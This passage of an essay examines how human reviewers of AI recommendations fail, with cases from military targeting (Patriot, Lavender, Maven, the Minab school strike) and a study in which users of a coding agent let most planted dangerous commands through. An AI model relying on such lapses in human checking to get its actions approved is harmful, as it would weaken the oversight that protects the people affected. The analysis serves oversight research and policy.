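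The prospect of blame may make reviewers careful mainly about mistakes that other people will notice. According to Green, American judges often keep defendants in jail before trial when software recommends releasing them. One likely reason is that people hear about it when a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can tell when a jailed defendant would not have committed one.

In targeting, the same motive would usually favour approval. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a truck is equally likely to be a launcher or a farm vehicle. Superiors learn of nine in ten launchers that an analyst wrongly rejects, because the launchers go on to fire, but only one in ten farm trucks that she wrongly approves. If both mistakes carry the same penalty, she is nine times as likely to be penalised for rejecting the truck as for approving it.

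Overriding a machine can also take more work than agreeing with it. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to help its staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and anyone who overrides it has had to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. An analyst who wrongly overrules a machine that has been right a thousand times will also have trouble explaining herself, so fear of blame is one cause of deference that could grow stronger with use.

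Armed forces have a strong tradition of holding the person in charge responsible. In Filler's example, a US Navy captain loses her command after her ship negligently collides with another while she is asleep in her cabin. But Filler warns that senior leaders may claim they lacked knowledge or control, which would push accountability down to operators who had no practical way to intervene.

### Evidence from civilian review

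Governments also rely on human review outside the armed forces. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on how people should oversee public-sector algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people could provide the oversight that any of these documents required. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were.

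Green concludes that such policies do harm because they make a poor algorithm look safe to use. He also finds a contradiction in them. Some of the guidance treats a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the machine as a rubber stamp, but if the machine is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer who regularly disagrees will usually be wrong to do so. Most of the evidence Green cites concerns how well people review, and less of it concerns whether they get worse as they keep using a system.

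People relied very little on AI advice in a large experiment by the European Commission's research centre (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a loan or a job. Some worked alone. Others had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told them which kind they had.

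Even when the AI's advice clearly favored one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people defer to machines by habit. Each person made only 12 choices, so the experiment does not show how a year of use would affect their decisions.

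Yet the advice changed the results. Professionals favoured women when working alone, lost that preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the discriminatory one. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, though they knew what it did. Small pushes in the same direction add up over many decisions, even when reviewers often reject the advice for their own reasons. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that checks by individuals were not enough. A changed rule in military software could likewise shift the overall pattern of strikes, even in a force whose analysts think for themselves.

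Practice may not teach people to spot bad advice. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers, describes an experiment in which people kept following a poor algorithm over several rounds, even after being told how it worked.

The most direct test of premise 3 comes from software development. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone proves little. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. The rate fell from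 about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not protecting their own work, and the company published the study in support of a product that replaces most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers who clicked without reading would also have reached their fiftieth request sooner, so some of the drop may reflect differences between testers rather than changes in each tester's behavior. Still, the drop from 17 percent to 5 percent is large, and even 17 percent is poor.

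According to other Anthropic data, which cover more than one session, about half of active users of the command-line version had by June 2026 written rules that let certain commands run without a request, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off altogether. Some of these users had surely decided, sensibly, that the requests were not worth their time. An analyst usually can't remove an approval step this way, but a commander who sees staff approve nearly everything may be tempted to.

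### Whether better conditions would help

Defenders of human review can reply that these are faults of workload and design. They can argue that Mackworth's results count against two-hour watches, but not against having a person watch a dial at all. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) makes a version of this argument for armed forces. It agrees that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce risk, but points out that armed forces have unusual control over how their people train and work. They can also decide which tasks a person should do. The US Navy, for example, tells F/A-18 pilots to watch closely during a catapult launch but keep their hands off the control stick, because the computer flies the aircraft more safely.

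Several findings support this reply. Mackworth's observers recovered after a rest. In an experiment described in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who had practised a detection task over several hundred trials, until it became automatic, showed no decline. Green mentions an evaluation in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of the software's errors. In the Claude Code data, users refuse only 3 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Many of those rejections may be matters of taste, but people evidently read a proposal when they have a real decision to make.

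The prevalence effect is harder to attribute to working conditions. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between searches with and without time limits. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe's group tried seven changes, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only one, mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, raised detection of rare targets, and it also produced more false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports what may be a better method. But mistakes are rare because the machine is accurate, and no armed force would make its software less accurate to keep its reviewers alert.

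Workload should be easier to change, since a headquarters can add reviewers or slow down. But armed forces buy targeting software largely so that fewer people can handle more targets. Ten reviewers splitting the thousand recommendations and spending ten minutes on each would need about two working days, which is too long when a launcher is about to move.

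## How human review worked in actual wars

Researchers running an experiment can vary the machine's advice and hold everything else constant, but in a war an analyst may wrongly approve a strike on a farmer's truck for several reasons. If she ignored contrary evidence that she had time to check, automation bias is a good explanation. If every record she could open listed the truck as a launcher, the data was at fault. Her commander may have ordered her to accept a certain share of mistakes, or she may have had only 20 seconds to decide. Training might reduce automation bias, but it would not correct a database error.

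The known cases are a skewed sample, because armed forces and journalists investigate shootdowns and bombed schools but not the routine cases in which an analyst rejects a proposed target. The known cases can therefore show how human review fails, but not how often.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, near the end of the Iran-Iraq War, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was one of the first to carry Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides the ship's missiles to them. Kahn and colleagues write in their 2024 study of automation bias that Aegis worked correctly. Its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but crew members reported a military aircraft descending as if to attack.

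The Vincennes crew had about seven minutes after the airliner took off to identify it. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark. One operator reported a code that Iranian fighters used, which he had probably picked up from an aircraft on the ground at the same airport. The Navy's inquiry concluded that, under stress, crew members had fitted the data to the attack they expected.

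They could have checked the altitude readings on their own consoles. The displays did not show directly whether an aircraft was climbing, but anyone who compared one reading with the next would have seen the altitude rise.

The captain deferred to his crew's spoken reports, so deference to a machine cannot explain this outcome. The crew seem to have misread the data rather than decided to distrust them, so it is not a clear case of algorithm aversion either. If they had relied on Aegis more, the airliner might have survived.

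The Navy teaches its sailors to doubt the equipment. A training manual from 1991 warns that the device for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones may be faulty. But it also says that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, the crew must assume the aircraft is an enemy. A sailor who follows this advice can distrust the machine and still shoot, so scepticism about automation doesn't necessarily make people more cautious about using force.

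### Patriot batteries, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system does much the same job on land. Like Aegis, it can identify aircraft and missiles, rank the threats and fire by itself while a person watches, ready to stop it. Kahn and colleagues show that the two services run these systems very differently. The Navy has several trained sailors identify each radar track, and they can do so even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default.

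That default made sense against ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to react. But in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Iraqi forces made nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 4,000 as a missile, it would have produced about ten false warnings, roughly as many as there were real attacks.

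On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the jet had sent no signal identifying it as friendly. Britain's board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. It also found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered models from around the world and not just those that Iraq might have had.

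The crew could have waited, and the board thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming straight at them, and they lacked their full communications equipment, which would have given them a wider picture of the airspace.

Deference explains much of what the Patriot operators did. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who found among Patriot operators an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the wrong identification before it could fire. In 2005, the Defense Science Board described a chain of human and mechanical failures, and criticised the system's displays and software as well as the way the Army operated it. Other critics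 said that Army training consisted of rote drills and gave operators little practice in judgment.

The case is less clear under Jovchevski and colleagues' strict definition, because the crew had little evidence against the machine beyond knowing generally that many friendly aircraft were flying. The excessive trust came from the Army, which had chosen the default mode and designed the drills.

On 2 April Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to be ready but did not mean to fire yet. Because the system was in automatic mode, it launched two missiles at once. If this account is right, the crew misunderstood what their own order would make the system do, rather than deferring to the machine.

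Kahn and colleagues trace some of the operators' trust to the Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. That resembles premise 3, except that a whole army grew less careful over a decade, rather than one analyst over a few months. Nobody had properly checked the successes that helped build the Army's trust, and the Patriot's 1991 record was much weaker than people thought at the time. In 1992, the US government's audit office found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of the system's engagements.

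### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent were right, and the army then approved the list for wide use. Keating, citing the same report, describes the army's reviewers as often a "rubber stamp". They spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man.

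That check could catch only one kind of mistake, a woman on a list that was supposed to contain none. According to the officers, Lavender's errors also included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one. To catch these, a reviewer would have had to examine the underlying intelligence, which the officers said the army did not require. One person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

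The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot tell from these statements how most reviews were done. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can require independent examination and still leave its staff only 20 seconds to do it.

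A Washington Post investigation in December 2024 put more weight on commanders' decisions. It reported that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. In some cases, poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction. Commanders had also raised the number of civilian deaths they would permit.

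If these accounts are right, orders explain more of the reviewers' behavior than automation bias does. A commander had accepted a measured error rate of one wrong name in ten, and a reviewer who approved a name after 20 seconds was doing what her superiors expected. She may also have trusted the software too much, but nobody outside the army can tell, because she had no real chance to check its output.

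### A student in Iraq

In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three people at an American base in Jordan. Iraq's government said the strikes had hit civilian sites as well as its own security forces. Later that month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Project Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war, this was the first time the US military had said this about particular strikes.

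Airwars and the Independent later identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials had acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, argues that his death tied a real person to a debate that governments had held largely in the abstract.

The public record does not show what the software reported about the site, what reviewers saw, or how long they had. The software may have labelled something wrongly, or it may have found a real military target whose destruction killed a bystander. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited, Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and less than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures gave reviewers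 good reason to be careful, but they cannot show what went wrong in one strike. The al-Rawi case is evidence that software played a part in choosing the targets, but not that anyone deferred to it.

### A thousand targets in a day

The US-Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026, and within 24 hours American forces had used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. CSIS estimates that this was ten times what had been possible before Maven. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

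A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though reviewers may have had longer for each because many people worked in parallel and analysts had built large target lists before the war. But Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said AI let his planners do hours or days of work in seconds, and Defense One (2026) concluded that Maven allowed targeting to move faster than people could validate its steps.

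In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said the systems had mostly worked as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of the officials, Steven Feldstein, thought leaders had confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military success. An analyst can check every target correctly without considering whether striking a thousand of them will help win the war.

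### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was one of the first day's targets. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182.

The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and American databases still listed it as a military site. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that Centcom officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. By then, the data had been wrong for years. The chronology below draws on The Decoder's account, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, and Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

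| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the naval base in one compound |
| 2016 | Images show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school |
| 2018 | An image shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An analyst records the change in a tool with no link to the official target database |
| 2026 | The site is still in the database as a military target when the war begins |

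The official database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people entering updates by hand. Its automated replacement is years late. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry. The imagery they used was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. If so, old imagery cannot fully explain why the entry went uncorrected, because a satellite image already showed a playground by 2018.

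Reviewers could have ordered a new image or looked for public information about the school. They could also have used target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

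### How far AI was to blame

Early accounts blamed people for the strike on a school in Iran. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that a common human error was probably the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it could take in far more information than the analysts who had missed the school.

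In September Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Erfan summarizes it in detail in a partisan newsletter. According to the headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, but the summary lists three failures: outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI under time pressure. Maven had reduced the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected the software to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

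That detail is the best evidence for automation bias in the case, and it suggests an error of omission. People who believe that a system flags outdated records will treat an unflagged record as current, but the platform apparently had no such function at the time. It is unclear from the summary whether the staff who expected a warning were the same people who reviewed the school.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, believed a person had made the final decision. Even if both claims are true, they don't show whether that person examined the recommendation. Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data".

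Similar mistakes happened before Maven. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubted the target, but his warnings did not stop the strike. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with American strikes in Afghanistan that hit a medical facility in 2015 and a group of misidentified civilians in 2021.

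The Minab strike therefore depended on bad data, which did not take AI to produce. If Maven contributed, it was more likely through speed. With a tenth as many targets, planners might have left the school off the first day's list or had time to check it again. But the entry had survived several slower reviews, so more time alone might not have saved the school.

The hurry came from an order for an extensive assault, not from anything about the school. Unlike a missile launcher, which may drive away while an analyst is checking it, a building will still be there the next day.

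Decisions made before the war had also removed people who might have checked the targets. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm, which called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. According to Bloomberg's account, Centcom's civilian harm team shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site. At ten minutes per target, ten people could have reviewed a thousand targets in about 17 hours, while one person would have needed nearly a week of nonstop work.

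Some of this may change if the Pentagon publishes its findings. More than 120 days after the strike, there was still no final official account (AP, 2026). An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that Centcom had received the findings of an independent investigation in April, and that the delay was because failures going back years needed further investigation.

### What changed in Maven

After the strike, Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a civilian use. Centcom also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

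These changes address what went wrong in Minab. Software that compares a target's database entry with a recent image or an online map could well have flagged the problem, so Semafor's argument about what AI could do was reasonable, even though Maven had not done it.

The changes also make it more reasonable for analysts to expect Maven to warn them about outdated entries. Before the strike, that expectation was wrong. Now it may be right most of the time, which gives analysts a better reason to stop checking for themselves. The students in Skitka's study missed many of the events that their automated aid failed to announce. Centcom could test whether its analysts behave similarly by planting outdated entries that Maven doesn't flag and counting how many the analysts catch.

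Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself. If it flags an error and an analyst removes the target from a strike list, someone must also change the database entry. Otherwise the correction, like the 2019 note, could exist in one part of the system but not in the part planners use.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the incident for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it. One of them called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

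The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Commanders planned an interception. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials called off the operation.

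Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's account of how officials caught the mistake. Just before the operation, they "dug deeper" into the report and found that the analyst had produced it with AI. CNN's sources do not explain who asked for the closer look or what prompted it. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying.

Keating considers the episode close to a textbook example of automation bias. That seems fair in the analyst's case, since the analyst had some of the source material and could probably have checked the chatbot's answer against it. But the diagnosis is partly a guess, because little is known about how much time the analyst had or how clear the original intelligence was.

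That explanation fits the people who received the report less well. They may not have known that AI was involved, and if they didn't, they could hardly have trusted it too much. According to Schuler, the familiar format made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. The recipients trusted it because it seemed to have come from the usual process, which is closer to premise 1 than to premise 2, but it had not been checked in the way they assumed.

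Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources. She said AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from. A weak analyst's report once had a fair chance of looking weak, but a chatbot can present the same poor reasoning in good prose with a professional layout.

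People did stop this mistake, and defenders of human review can fairly count it as a success. But the analyst and everyone who planned the interception missed the error before anyone traced it to the chatbot. Senior officials also had an obvious reason to examine the evidence again, because boarding a Chinese ship was an exceptional act that could have led to a war between nuclear powers, whereas the school in Minab was one target among a thousand.

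### Telling the causes apart

The table gives the best-supported cause of each outcome and how well automation bias explains it. The Patriot shootdowns have separate rows because the two crews made different mistakes.

| Case | Best-supported cause | Evidence for automation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Stress and the expectation of an attack | None, since the machine's data were right |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Trust taught by training, with a minute to decide | Strong |
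| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Automatic mode and a misunderstood order | Weak |
| Lavender | Orders about how much to check and how many errors to accept | Possible, but hard to separate from the orders |
| Al-Rawi | Unknown | None available |
| Minab | Bad data, then haste and staff cuts | Partial, since some staff expected a warning |
| Chinese ship | The analyst's reliance on a chatbot, then trust in a standard report | Fairly strong for the analyst, weak for the readers |

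Time pressure is hard to separate from orders. The Tornado approached the Patriot battery at high speed, so the crew could not choose to take longer. But Israeli reviewers had 20 seconds and Centcom's planners had a crowded first day largely because commanders had decided how many targets to strike and how soon. A commander who sets such a pace also decides how much people can check, whether or not anyone puts that in writing.

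The Tornado shootdown clearly supports premise 2 of the compliance argument as a claim about individual psychology, and the case of the Chinese ship supports it fairly well. In the other cases, people checked too little mainly because their superiors had given them little time, few colleagues or a low standard to meet. The result can be the same, since a reviewer without time to look will miss a changed rule as easily as one who trusts the machine. But a commander can add staff or slow the pace by giving an order, although this wouldn't work for an analyst's bias.

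## How a change of policy can pass unnoticed

Premise 4 of the compliance argument is that the rules a machine applies can change while the steps that people see and carry out stay the same. It concerns changes that the people approving targets, or the citizens they act for, have no occasion to judge. The Israeli reviewers who reportedly had 20 seconds for each name are a different case, because they knew how little time they had.

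### Lowering a cut-off

In the earlier example, lowering the cut-off from 0.9 to 0.8 made the software flag 900 vehicles as possible missile launchers instead of 300. Suppose that 30 of the original 300 are not launchers, and neither are half of the 600 extra ones. Analysts reject 60 percent of the wrong vehicles and approve all the right ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Cut-off 0.9 | Cut-off 0.8 |
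|---|---|---|
| Vehicles flagged | 300 | 900 |
| Not launchers | 30 | 330 |
| Rejected by analysts | 18 | 198 |
| Wrongly approved | 12 | 132 |

The force still uses the same forms and approval steps for every vehicle, but it now approves attacks on 132 farm trucks and buses instead of 12.

Analysts now reject 22 percent of the flagged vehicles, up from 6 percent, which should serve as a warning. But if somebody lowered the cut-off by a hundredth each week for ten weeks, the rejection rate would rise by less than two percentage points a week on average, and people could attribute that to a run of bad weather or poor images.

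A changed limit on civilian deaths gives no such clue. On 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, Israel's military command let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians, and widened the range of targets they could hit. In earlier Gaza campaigns, according to the New York Times investigation that revealed the order, officers had often needed to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians. Sometimes they could risk five, and only rarely ten or more. An order the next day capped the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day, but commanders dropped the cap two days later.

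The Times published this in December 2024, more than 14 months after the order, although officers had described similar limits to +972 Magazine in April of that year. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack and said they remained within the law.

The officers who applied the order knew about it and could have objected, but in the days after the massacre many of them may have agreed with it. Citizens and foreign governments could not judge the change when it mattered most. The order did not depend on software, though Lavender supplied thousands of names to which officers could apply the new limit.

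### New meanings for old words

Officials can also keep a numerical limit the same but change what counts toward it. In 2012 The New York Times reported that the Obama administration counted all men of military age killed in a drone strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later showed they were not. That definition lowered the reported civilian toll without reducing the number of people killed. If a programmer put the same definition into software that estimates civilian harm before a strike, the estimates would fall too, and some strikes that used to need a general's consent would no longer need it.

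A weapon's category can change in the same way. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons able to act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require crews to use them that way. A new instruction could move such a weapon into the autonomous category without any change to its hardware.

A model update can have a similar effect even when nobody intends to change policy. If the supplier retrains the model on new images, the model may give a score of 0.9 to different trucks than it did last month. The supplier may consider the update routine, and it may well improve the model on average. But the US military uses Maven in every combatant command, as Bloomberg Government reported, so one update could change which vehicles get a yellow box across much of the world. A headquarters would have to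 run the old and new versions on the same images and compare the results to discover this.

### Colorado's benefits software

The best documented case of software changing the rules comes from welfare. In 2004 Colorado began using a new computer system to decide who qualified for medical aid, food stamps and other benefits. A contractor's programmers had to turn state and federal rules into code. Danielle Citron, a law professor, writes in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that they put about 900 incorrect rules into the system.

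Some of the errors amounted to new policy. The system denied medical aid to women with breast or cervical cancer by applying income and asset limits that were not in the law. It also refused food stamps to people with past drug convictions, in violation of Colorado law. No legislators had voted for these changes or officials proposed them. Citron argues that the programmers had in effect made law, without the public notice and comment that agencies must provide before they change a rule.

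Caseworkers still took applications, entered answers and issued decisions, so the visible steps stayed much the same. At first, probably nobody knew that the rules were different, not even the people who had written them. In every military case someone knew, so Colorado is a better example of premise 4.

The errors came to light because they hurt people who could complain. Applicants knew what they had requested, received a decision, and could check it against published law or find a lawyer to do so. A farmer whose truck fits a miscoded definition of a launcher receives no notice of the decision, and his family cannot look up the definition. Such errors could therefore last longer in targeting software, unless someone inside the armed forces compares the code with the orders it is meant to carry out.

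### The bombing of Cambodia

In March 1969 President Richard Nixon began bombing North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, a neutral country, and ordered the raids kept secret. B-52 bombers flew more than 3,500 sorties there over 14 months, while the paperwork described raids in South Vietnam.

Planners requested strikes on targets just inside South Vietnam, and commanders approved them in the usual way. Flight crews attended an ordinary briefing, and officers then told the pilots and navigators to follow any directions from radar stations on the ground. Major Hal Knight supervised the crew at one of those stations. On the day of a raid, a courier brought him the real coordinates, and his crew used a computer to work out when the planes should release their bombs. Afterwards, Knight burned the documents and reported that the planes had hit the targets in South Vietnam.

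These reports went into the military's computer records. When a Senate committee later asked for a list of raids, the Pentagon sent a classified list that showed no B-52 strikes in Cambodia before May 1970.

Nixon, his closest advisers, a small number of officers and a few members of Congress knew the truth, but Robert Seamans, the civilian head of the Air Force, did not. The New York Times reported raids on Cambodia as early as May 1969, but the story had little effect, and the official record contradicted it. The concealment ended only after Knight wrote to Senator William Proxmire in early 1973 and testified that July. A year later the House Judiciary Committee voted 26 to 12 against an article of impeachment over the secret bombing.

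Weizenbaum wrote in his 1976 book that the Pentagon had "fixed" its computers to turn genuine strike reports into false ones. According to Knight's testimony, however, people filed the false reports and the computers only stored them. Weizenbaum was still right that officials who read the printouts had little reason to doubt them.

The secret bombing of Cambodia shows that a war policy can change unnoticed even when every form is complete. The change required many people, including couriers, radar crews, pilots and navigators, who had to be told enough to do their part. One of them eventually told the Senate.

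### Directive 3000.09 and the new targeting doctrine

Two documents set out much of what the Pentagon expects of people in a machine-driven war process, and both came up for revision in 2026.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012. The current version is from January 2023. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Cove, an Australian Army site, lists this alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how much judgment or oversight is required, so officials can change their practice without changing the wording. Defenders of the wording can answer that a ship under missile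 attack and a planned strike on a building need different amounts of judgment. In February 2024 The Washington Times asked the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, about the policy. He thought it was no longer possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, though somebody would always be accountable.

Other requirements in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* are more definite. The directive requires a display that trained operators can readily understand and that shows which actions they must take and which the system will take. It also requires the technology and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". But these requirements don't cover decision-support systems such as Maven.

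The joint targeting doctrine covers how all the services choose targets. Under the existing rules, a person starts each action. According to Amoussou's summary of Bloomberg's June report, the unpublished version that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 also describes future systems in which AI starts some steps while a person supervises.

Commentators disagree about how much this changes. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a software company's blog post, quotes the doctrine as describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Wondrasek takes this to mean that commanders will no longer approve each strike in advance. The quoted words don't settle that, because they could describe software that fires at a truck or software that only sends a drone for a second look at it. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do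 not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement. The doctrine also addresses automation bias, in a warning against over-reliance on AI output that Wondrasek quotes.

The change did leave a public trace. On 1 May the U.S. Air Force released its own revised targeting doctrine and mentioned in its newsletter that the revision included updates from the joint doctrine, among them 50 revised definitions. It didn't list the definitions or name the edition they came from, but someone following the subject closely could have guessed, eight weeks before Bloomberg's story, that something had changed.

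This change, too, was hidden mainly from people outside the military, since officers who work with the doctrine will know what it permits. A Joint Chiefs representative told Bloomberg that the revision had taken several years and drew on lessons from various operations.

### "Any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for advanced AI models (Klare, 2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. The Pentagon rejected them on 27 February and labelled the company a supply-chain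 risk.

Pentagon officials said that they had no intention of using the models in either way. The two sides were arguing about who could change the rule later. No US statute specifically banned fully autonomous weapons. The main restraint was Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself. If it did, "any lawful use" would immediately cover whatever the new version allowed, whereas a limit in a contract stays until both sides agree to remove it.

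Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's January memo on AI apparently dropped a requirement that operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise appropriate human judgment.

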